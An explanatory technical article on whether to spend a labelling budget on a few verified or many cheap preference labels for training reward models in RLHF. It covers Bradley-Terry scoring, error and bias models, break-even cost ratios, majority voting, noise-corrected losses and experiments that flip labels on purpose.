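# Few verified preference labels or many cheap ones for training reward models

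## How preference labels train a reward model, and what verifying a label means

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, meant to be higher for better responses. Developers of AI assistants use that number to train a language model to give better answers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns what makes a good answer from comparisons rather than from written rules. In each comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one.

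A fixed budget can pay for many quick comparisons, or for fewer in which the rater first looks up the facts, runs the code or works through the reasoning. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) follow their own intuitions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they explain that they did so hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give them about as much value for the money as a smaller, more heavily validated dataset. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also favored quantity. The majority vote of three workers matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single worker, but they still usually bought one label per comparison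 so that they could label more comparisons.

### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

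$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\Delta$ is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means that 50% of raters should prefer the first response, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

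Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss that Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write as

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Training on a pair raises its margin $\Delta$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that margin has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. If the model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 3, a correct label produces a gradient of about 0.05, because there is little left to learn. Reversing that label produces a gradient of about 0.95 in the wrong direction, roughly twenty times as large.

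Developers then put the trained reward model to work in one of two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes, so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

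where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The penalty matters because both methods search for responses with unusually high scores, and they will find the places where the score is too high by mistake. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised lightly against an early reward model, people liked the summaries better. When they pushed further, people liked them less, and eventually the score and human preference ran in opposite directions.

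### Cheap labels and verified labels

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. Response A is a polished paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps, the ceremony and the weeks saved on the voyage to India, and gives the opening date as November 1859. Response B is just "It opened in 1869."

A rater working quickly sees that response A is detailed and confident and response B is curt. Both dates look plausible, and nothing on the screen shows that either is wrong, so the rater picks A. A rater who looks up the dates finds that digging began in April 1859 and the canal opened in November 1869. Response A gives the starting date as the completion date, so this rater picks B.

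A cheap label is a preference given without checking the claims, code or reasoning in the responses. A verified label is a preference a rater gives after checking what can be checked, under a set protocol. The distinction depends on the procedure, not the person, so a historian who skims two answers produces a cheap label, as does a chatbot user who clicks on a favourite.

An AI judge can produce verified or unverified labels. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When it first solved the problem alone and then used its solution as a reference, the count fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but the result is still instructive. GPT-4 could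 solve an elementary problem when asked separately, yet misjudge answers to the same problem when it didn't check them against its own solution.

Human raters in the early datasets mostly worked without one too. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that led nowhere. Quick raters may not reach the false claim. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse. Raters often chose a response before they finished reading, and the words they skipped were clustered near the ends of responses.

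Verification protocols vary. For the audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators compared anonymous responses with a reference answer in view. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. They could also declare a tie or reject both responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data on a large scale, annotators could consult search engines and leading language models. They prioritized pairs tagged as objective and discarded any pair they could not decide. Discarding those pairs tilts a verified dataset towards questions that have answers, so it differs from a cheap one in content as well as accuracy. Verified labels can still be wrong, since the language model that helps with the check can make mistakes too.

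### Error, bias and taste

The error rate of a set of labels is the share that pick the response a careful check would find worse. A reward model can learn very different things from two datasets with the same error rate, depending on which labels are wrong.

Some errors are random, such as when a rater means to choose B but clicks on A, or loses concentration at the end of a shift. These errors don't depend on what the responses contain, so they average out over many labels.

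Other errors occur mostly on close pairs. If both responses give 1869 and one adds the day of the month, raters will split, and the same rater may choose differently next week. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and picked the same side only 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) describes this pattern with a simulated rater who prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l))/\gamma\big)$, where $r^*$ is the true quality and a larger $\gamma$ makes the rater less reliable. With $\gamma = 1$ this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so the training method already accounts for these errors,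 and a split vote indicates that the gap in quality is small.

Systematic errors favour some feature of the response, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. The quick rater who chose the polished paragraph about the canal made such an error, and other raters who work the same way would make it too. From their labels, a reward model learns to value polish over accuracy, and adding more of these labels reinforces the bias. Bai and colleagues found a similar case with a test question about how a US presidential election works. The better response was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was a fluent explanation that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and the winning threshold at 250. Their reward models scored the fluent one much higher. The researchers had written both responses by hand and suspected that the unfamiliar style of the text was part of the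 reason, so the labels may not be the only cause.

Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question that looking up facts can't settle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair and found that raters clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each pair. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgment, and the three researchers who did it agreed with one another only moderately. If these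 proportions hold elsewhere, checking the facts would leave most disagreement between raters unresolved.

Bradley-Terry models still handle differences in taste poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models assigned about the same margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed as to pairs on which everyone agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

The line between taste and error can be hard to draw, and researchers draw it differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation that hides the true label, usually because of fixable mistakes or unclear instructions, and counts disagreement rooted in belief or experience as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation, because only systematic variation has structure a model can learn. But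 a model learns a shared misconception the same way it learns a shared taste, and a preference for longer answers can be either. When deciding what to spend on verification, the useful test is whether a check could change the label, as it could for the canal but not for the goldfish.

### What the historical agreement rates measured

A few agreement rates from 2020 to 2023 compare different groups of people on different tasks, but papers on preference data often quote them as if they were error rates. The InstructGPT figures in the table come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's first widely used instruction-following models.

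| Source | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| | Labelers outside the training group | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | Graduate-level raters with each other | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |

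Later papers have blurred some of these. Shen and colleagues give the summarisation figure as 76%. Gao and colleagues write that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, are noisy. They got those numbers by subtracting agreement rates of 81% and 63% from 100%. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues describe as more skilled than average crowdworkers. The 37% also includes every case in which only one of two raters called a tie. The 19–37% is therefore how often fairly expert raters disagreed, and nobody had established which of them was right.

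Even in the simplest case, disagreement overstates error. Take two raters who each err independently with probability $\varepsilon$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

If raters make errors independently, agreement of 73% corresponds to an error rate of about 16% for each rater, not 27%. But if every rater wrongly prefers the polished paragraph about the canal, both agreement and the error rate are 100%.

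*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found something close to this. Its crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether a response contained a factual error (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). A second experiment prompted models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' verdicts with the researchers' own careful annotation of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers acknowledge that they are not neutral judges, but measuring agreement among crowdworkers could not have revealed the missed errors.

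Discussion also raises agreement, but the increase alone doesn't show why people agreed. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons. Some of that gain must come from one person pointing out what the other had missed, and some may come from one person deferring to the other.

### Measuring the result

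Pairwise accuracy is one of four measures that recur in the experiments on label quality. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, and chance is 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labelers from their training group and 69.6% on others. Labelers in the training group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted their choices about as well as another labeler in the group would have. Errors in the test labels also affect this measure. If 16% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 84%. If the errors are systematic, a reward model that has learned the same bias will score higher than one that hasn't.

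Unlike accuracy, the reward margin measures how strongly the model prefers one response. For helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the margin almost exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Errors in training labels can shrink margins long before they reverse rankings, so accuracy may stay high while the training signal weakens. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of scores a reward model gave to a language model's own outputs correlated strongly with how much reward rose during reinforcement learning, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

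Best-of-N gain is how much better an independent judge rates the response the reward model selects from N samples than a single random sample. It tests the reward model on the responses it scores highest, which are the ones optimisation will favour. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores predicted best-of-N results well, but that results after reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

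Win rate compares finished systems by the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But a win rate is only as reliable as its judge. A judge who does not check dates would score the 1859 answer as a win. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the greater length of their model's summaries, its preference rate against human-written ones fell by about 5 points.

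## Theory: how many cheap labels one verified label is worth

Simple algebra gives the number of cheap labels worth one verified label if the cheap labels err at random, but there may be no such number if they share a systematic error.

### Random errors and the break-even cost ratio

Let $p$ be the share of careful raters who would prefer response A to response B. Suppose a quick rater chooses as a careful one would, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ the label flips. The share of quick labels favouring A is then

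$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The signal here is A's lead over an even split, and flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies that lead by $1-2\varepsilon$. If 80% of careful raters prefer A and 30% of the quick labels are flipped, A gets 62% of the quick labels, so its lead falls from 30 points to 12.

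Anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed lead by $1-2\varepsilon$, but the division magnifies the sampling noise too. For a fairly close pair, the observed share has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ after $N$ labels, so the corrected share has one of about $1/\big(2(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{N}\big)$. With $n$ perfect labels it would be $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Setting the two equal gives

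$$N = \frac{n}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

At an error rate of 30%, it takes 6.25 labels to match one perfect label.

The same factor appears in more realistic settings. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper proves that, for a simplified class of models and responses varied enough to learn from, roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs are enough to reach the same quality. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer.

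Work on crowdsourcing closes part of that gap. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) shows that a number of workers per task proportional to $\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ is both necessary and sufficient to reduce the error on each task to $\delta$. Here $q$ is the collective reliability of the crowd, which *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) defines as the average of $(2a-1)^2$ over workers, where $a$ is each worker's accuracy. Since $a = 1-\varepsilon$, this is the average of $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

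Averaging the squares matters when raters differ in accuracy. If half of them are always right and half guess at random, the overall error rate is 25%. The group's reliability is 0.5, compared with 0.25 if every rater had a 25% error rate. The mixed group's labels are therefore worth twice as much, provided someone can identify the raters who are guessing.

Verified labels contain errors as well, so the comparison needs both error rates. A budget buys labels in inverse proportion to their price, and each label counts for $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a perfect one. The break-even cost ratio, meaning how many times more a verified label may cost before cheap labels become the better buy, is therefore

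$$\frac{c_{\text{verified}}}{c_{\text{cheap}}} = \left(\frac{1-2\varepsilon_{\text{verified}}}{1-2\varepsilon_{\text{cheap}}}\right)^2$$

| Error rate of cheap labels | Signal left | Cheap labels per perfect label | Break-even cost ratio if verified labels err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 | 16 |
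| 43% | 0.14 | 51 | 33 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 | 64 |

For ordinary error rates these ratios are low. Cutting the 16% error rate estimated for the summarisation researchers to 10% justifies paying only 1.4 times as much. For HH-RLHF the ratio would be 9.5 even if the crowdworkers were wrong every time they disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, which was in roughly 37% of cases. If checking costs 30 times as much as a quick judgment, cheap labels have to be wrong about 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, before checking is worth the money.

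The ratio also rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%, so a rough estimate of the error rate gives a very rough ratio. If a developer checks 100 cheap labels and finds 30 errors, the standard error on that 30% is 4.6 points, which puts the break-even ratio between about 2.6 and 6.7.

### Where the assumptions break

The derivation used a close pair. When careful raters would be nearly unanimous, perfect labels have less sampling noise of their own, and flips do relatively more damage. The variance that each label contributes to the corrected share is exactly

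$$\frac{1}{4(1-2\varepsilon)^2} - \left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

For a pair on which 90% of careful raters agree, the break-even ratio between labels with 30% and 10% error is 6.1 instead of 4. The table therefore gives a lower bound on the ratio, provided every pair has the same flip rate.

Labeling errors usually don't fall evenly across pairs. Many fall on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response does little harm. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares the two patterns in a simulated lunar-landing task, using an agent that learns only from comparisons. With clean labels, the agent scored 262. Flipping about 25% of labels independently cut the average score to 70, with enormous variation between runs. When about the same share of flips fell on near-ties, the agent scored 258. A version of the agent with a critic (a second network that learns to predict future reward) scored 259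 even under independent flips, presumably because the critic pools many comparisons. Landing a simulated spacecraft is very different from judging essays, but the result shows that the harm from a given error rate depends heavily on which labels are wrong.

The formula also breaks down when more than 50% of labels are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human preference labels for two simulated robot-hand tasks contradicted the simulator's own reward in 60% of pairs for one task and 55% for the other. Putting 60% into the formula gives 25 labels per perfect label, the same as 40%, because squaring removes the minus sign. But when most labels are wrong, each further label makes a model more confident in the wrong ranking.

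Whether verification is worth its price also depends on the cost of obtaining each example, which Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, separate from the cost of labelling it. Two responses from a language model cost almost nothing, but a prompt written by a specialist may cost more than the label. Suppose a cheap label costs 1, a verified one costs 6, and each new pair costs 1. If the break-even ratio is 4, verification is too expensive on label costs alone, where the ratio is 6. Including the pairs lowers the ratio to 7 to 2, or 3.5, which makes verification the better buy.

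The algebra concerns a single share, but a reward model must generalise across thousands of prompts. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much a larger set of comparisons helps a real network. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones and trained much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices between responses. For each small model, they recorded the largest gain in true score from best-of-N selection, with N up to 8,192.

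That gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The proposed explanation treats the task as picking the best of many responses. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of $m$ responses beats the average by about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses.

Aouad and colleagues then replaced the clean labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The trend held, though the curve now accounted for 95% of the variation in gains for the smallest model and 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, down from 99% for both. They did not try noisy labels on the largest model. In their theory, the same trend appears under noise but only with more comparisons, which they suggest is why the fit was looser. They did not measure how many more comparisons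 are needed.

If those flips had been uniform, the 300,000 noisy labels would have been worth about 32,000 clean ones by the rule above. On a $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, losing that nine-tenths of the information would remove only about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because each additional comparison adds less than the one before. The real loss was probably smaller, since Bradley-Terry flips fall mostly on close pairs. This analysis does not cover systematic error, because the noisy labels came from the same true scores, with no bias toward anything else.

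### Asking several quick raters instead

Rather than pay one person to check, a developer can ask several people for a quick opinion and take the majority. Sheng and colleagues give the standard formula for the accuracy of a vote among $2k+1$ raters, each right with probability $a$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{2k+1}{i}\, a^{\,2k+1-i}\,(1-a)^{i}$$

If raters err 30% of the time, a majority vote of three has an error rate of 21.6%, a vote of five 16.3%, and a vote of nine 9.9%. Matching one verified label with a 10% error rate therefore takes nine cheap labels, although it was worth four in the break-even calculation.

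The difference arises because voting uses all the labels on one pair and then discards the size of the majority. A three-rater vote with 21.6% error counts for $(1-0.432)^2 = 0.32$ of a perfect label, while the same three labels on three different pairs count for $3 \times 0.16 = 0.48$. If new pairs are free, it is better to put each label on a different pair.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached that conclusion for image classification. They proved that when the labelling budget is fixed and unlabelled examples cost nothing, labelling each example once is the best policy if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, labelling once was also best at much lower accuracy, including in a test on real crowd labels with a budget of 35,000 annotations. A rater with the 16% error rate inferred from the summarisation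 project would be right 84% of the time, just above the threshold, which supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to buy one label per comparison.

Their result depends on the learning method, though. Khetan and colleagues train a model on the raw labels, grade each worker by how often the model agrees with them, then retrain with more weight on the reliable workers. An older method couldn't grade workers when each image had only one label, and its results improved with five.

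Sheng and colleagues found more cases in which repeated labeling helps. They trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated labelers. On one dataset, with labelers who were right 60% of the time and a starting set of 100 examples, relabeling those examples helped more than adding new ones, even when new examples were free. With 80% accuracy and 50 examples, adding new examples helped more. The first result conflicts with the simple rule, probably because a decision tree trained on labels that are 40% wrong learns many of the mistakes. When an example cost three times as much as a label, five votes per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets at 60% accuracy and tied on the other.

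A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best rater. By their formula for unequal raters, combining someone who is right 90% of the time with a 70% rater and one who guesses at random gives a majority vote that is right only 80% of the time.

All these figures assume that raters err independently. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), the extended version of the 2008 paper, states this assumption explicitly. Sheng and colleagues expected real labelers to have correlated errors. Suppose every quick rater gets the same 20% of pairs wrong, including the one with the polished paragraph about the Suez Canal, and independent mistakes on the other pairs bring each rater's error rate to 30%. Nine votes then leave an error rate of 20.2% instead of 9.9%, and no number of votes gets it below 20%.

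Shared errors also defeat more sophisticated schemes. The best strategy that Sheng and colleagues tested bought extra labels where both the existing votes and the model were uncertain. Its average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for relabelling everything in turn. But when all the raters make the same mistake, their votes show no uncertainty, so the strategy would buy few extra labels. Grading workers by their agreement with a model is worse, because it can penalise correct answers. The one rater who looked up the canal's opening date would disagree with the crowd and with any model trained on the crowd's labels, so that rater's correct labels would be given less weight.

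### The bias floor

To see what a shared error does to the exchange rate, suppose each label is a noisy measurement of how much better one kind of response is than another. Verified measurements scatter around the true value with standard deviation $s$. Cheap ones have the same scatter but center on a value that is off by $B$, because quick raters give extra credit for polish. The expected squared error of an average is its bias squared plus its variance, so

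$$\text{cheap:}\quad B^2 + \frac{s^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{verified:}\quad \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Adding cheap labels shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The first term, $B^2$, is the bias floor, the error that remains however many cheap labels one buys. With $s = 1$ and $B = 0.1$, the floor is 0.01, and 100 verified labels reach the same error. More than 100 verified labels give a lower error than any number of cheap ones.

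Cheap labels become worse substitutes well before that point. The number needed to match $n$ verified labels is $N = 1/(1/n - 0.01)$:

| Verified labels | Cheap labels needed to match them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 900 |
| 99 | 9,900 |
| 100 or more | no number is enough |

The better purchase depends on the size of the budget when the cheap labels' errors are systematic, but not when they are random. With systematic errors, if a verified label costs $k$ times as much as a cheap one, cheap labels are the better purchase only while the budget would buy fewer than $(k-1)\,s^2/B^2$ of them. For $k = 30$ and the same values of $s$ and $B$, verified labels become better once the budget would buy 2,900 cheap labels, or about 97 verified ones. Preference datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, so a bias of this size would matter well before a dataset reached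 a typical size.

Halving the bias $B$ to 0.05 raises the threshold from 100 verified labels to 400, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 25. Verified labels can also be biased, for example if the protocol rewards answers that resemble the reference, and then they have a floor too. At large budgets, verification is worth the money only if its floor is lower than that of cheap labels.

A reward model is not a single average, and its bias shows up mainly on pairs where the more polished response is the less accurate one. The theoretical model also exaggerates the choice between the two kinds of label, since a developer can use a few verified labels to measure the bias of many cheap ones and subtract it. Some labels still have to be verified, because the bias $B$ can't be estimated from the cheap labels alone.

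### Correcting the loss for known noise

Training can be corrected for random label flips. Without this correction, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns the flipped probabilities, which shrinks its margins. At a 30% flip rate, a pair with a true margin of 3 should have a 95% preference, but the labels show only 68%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.76. A true margin of 1 becomes 0.37. The ranking stays the same, but the larger margin is now about twice the smaller one instead of three times, and no margin can exceed 0.85.

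Chowdhury and colleagues remove this distortion with a corrected loss. If $L$ is the usual loss on a pair as labelled and $L_{\text{rev}}$ is the loss with the label reversed, they train on

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a 30% flip rate, the corrected loss gives each pair a weight of 1.75 with its given label and −0.75 with the label reversed. Averaged over the flips, the reversed terms cancel, leaving exactly the loss on clean labels. The correction removes the distortion but can't restore the information lost to the flips, so training still needs the extra labels.

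They tested the correction by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the ground truth, and they flipped 40% of the 10,000 labels. Ordinary DPO ended with a mean score of 0.88 out of 1, and the corrected version with 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. They flipped the labels uniformly, which is the case the correction fits best.

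The corrected loss needs the value of $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their proofs and tune it by cross-validation in practice, which works if the validation labels are clean. Unchecked labels alone are not enough to estimate it, as Cai and Li (2025) show in *Users as Annotators*, a study of chatbot users choosing between two models' responses. Suppose 60% of clicks favour model A. Perhaps every user is paying attention and 60% of them prefer A. Or perhaps any attentive user would prefer A, but carelessness makes 40% of the labels wrong. Both cases produce the same clicks, so collecting more clicks can't distinguish them. Cai and Li solve this by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs, which determines the true preference rate and lets them infer how careless each user is.

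Two recent methods try to do without the checked labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss $\ell$ for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $K$. Under flips, the expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

Any model that minimises the clean loss also minimises this one, so training doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ remains, so the signal is as weak as before. The guarantee covers the ranking of responses but not the size of the margins, and it holds only if the chance of a label being flipped doesn't depend on what the responses contain.

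Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, go further and estimate the share of flipped labels from the noisy data alone. They applied their method to Anthropic's preference data, removed the pairs it flagged, and got better results from several training methods. The estimate assumes that a well-trained model will assign flipped labels a very low probability. That is plausible for obvious mistakes, but on a close pair a flipped label is nearly as probable as the correct one. A model that has learned to favor polish also won't assign a low probability to a label that prefers a polished answer with the wrong date for the Suez Canal.

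## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

According to the algebra, random flips should shrink a reward model's margins well before they change its rankings. Researchers can check this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a chosen share of pairs, retraining the reward model and testing it on unaltered pairs. The best-known result of this kind, that reward models tolerate 30–40% flipped labels, comes from a single paper, and how impressive it looks depends on how one measures the drop in performance.

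### The 30–40% claim

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (ratings by an AI judge), LMSYS (votes by users of a site that pits chatbots against each other) and SafeRLHF (comparisons that focus on safety). On each, they trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and they found performance unaffected until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept these shares of their peak accuracy:

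| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Keeping 79–95% sounds like a mild loss, but chance is 50%. A model that fell from 70% accuracy to coin-tossing would still keep 71% of its peak. A better measure is the share of accuracy above chance that survives. If the clean accuracy is $A$ and a fraction $f$ of it remains, that share is

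$$\frac{fA - 0.5}{A - 0.5}$$

Shen and colleagues plot their clean accuracies without listing them, so the conversion needs an assumed starting point:

| Clean accuracy | Above-chance share left if 95.4% of peak remains | If 90% remains | If 78.9% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 80% | 57% | 9% |
| 70% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| 80% | 88% | 73% | 44% |

A later experiment on HH-RLHF suggests what Llama2-7B's accuracy may have been before any labels were flipped. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained a small reward model on the same dataset. Flipping half of the labels, which leaves no information in them, lowered the model's accuracy by 17.4 points, to chance, so its accuracy with clean labels was about 67%. If Llama2-7B also started there, keeping 78.9% of its peak accuracy at 30% flips left it at 53%, with only a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Even if it had started at 100%,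 it would have lost 42% of that advantage.

That was the worst of the 16 results, and most were much better. With 30% of labels flipped, Wu's model lost 4.5 of its 17.4 percentage points above chance, so it kept 74% of its above-chance accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25% of its labels with random ones, and accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, which preserves 89% of the above-chance accuracy. But a random label is right about half the time, so this is closer to flipping 12.5% of the labels.

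Some of Llama2-7B-chat's resistance to flipped labels on HH-RLHF may come from earlier training, because its developers had already fine-tuned it on part of that dataset with unflipped labels. Its 92.7%, the only HH-RLHF figure that looks reassuring, is therefore suspect. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, where scores for ordinary chat and safety held up until about 40% of the labels were flipped. In the harder chat and reasoning categories, most of the models scored too low even with clean labels for a decline to be visible.

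Their data also allow a rough test of the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule for random errors, by which a dataset with 30% flips is worth as much as a clean one 16% of its size. In a separate experiment without flips, models needed 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy. If flipping labels only removed information, the models trained on flipped HH-RLHF labels should therefore also have kept about 95% of their peak. They kept 79–93%, so discarding five-sixths of the dataset would probably have done less harm than flipping 30% of it. The rule understates the damage on clear-cut pairs, and the models may also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

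### Flips on top of existing errors

These experiments treat the original labels as correct, but HH-RLHF had plenty of errors before anyone flipped anything. If a share $\varepsilon_1$ of labels is already wrong and an experimenter flips a random share $\varepsilon_2$, some of the flips correct existing mistakes. The total error rate is

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_2) + \varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_1)$$

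Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, each group was wrong about 25% of the time. Flipping 30% of such labels gives a total error rate of 40% rather than 55%, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. Wu puts the existing error rate of HH-RLHF at 10–15%, which would make the total about 35%.

The error rate before any labels are flipped matters because a dataset with 25% random errors has already lost half its signal. Adding flips to that dataset measures how much performance drops as the error rate rises, for example from 25% to 40%. It can't measure how much performance would improve as the error rate fell from 25% towards zero, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to pay for verification. If the existing errors are systematic, random flips weaken the bias and the true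 signal by the same factor, so the experiment can't show how much harm the bias was doing.

Errors in the test labels matter less for the converted figures. Random test errors shrink above-chance accuracy by the same factor before and after the flips, so they don't change the share of it that survives the flips.

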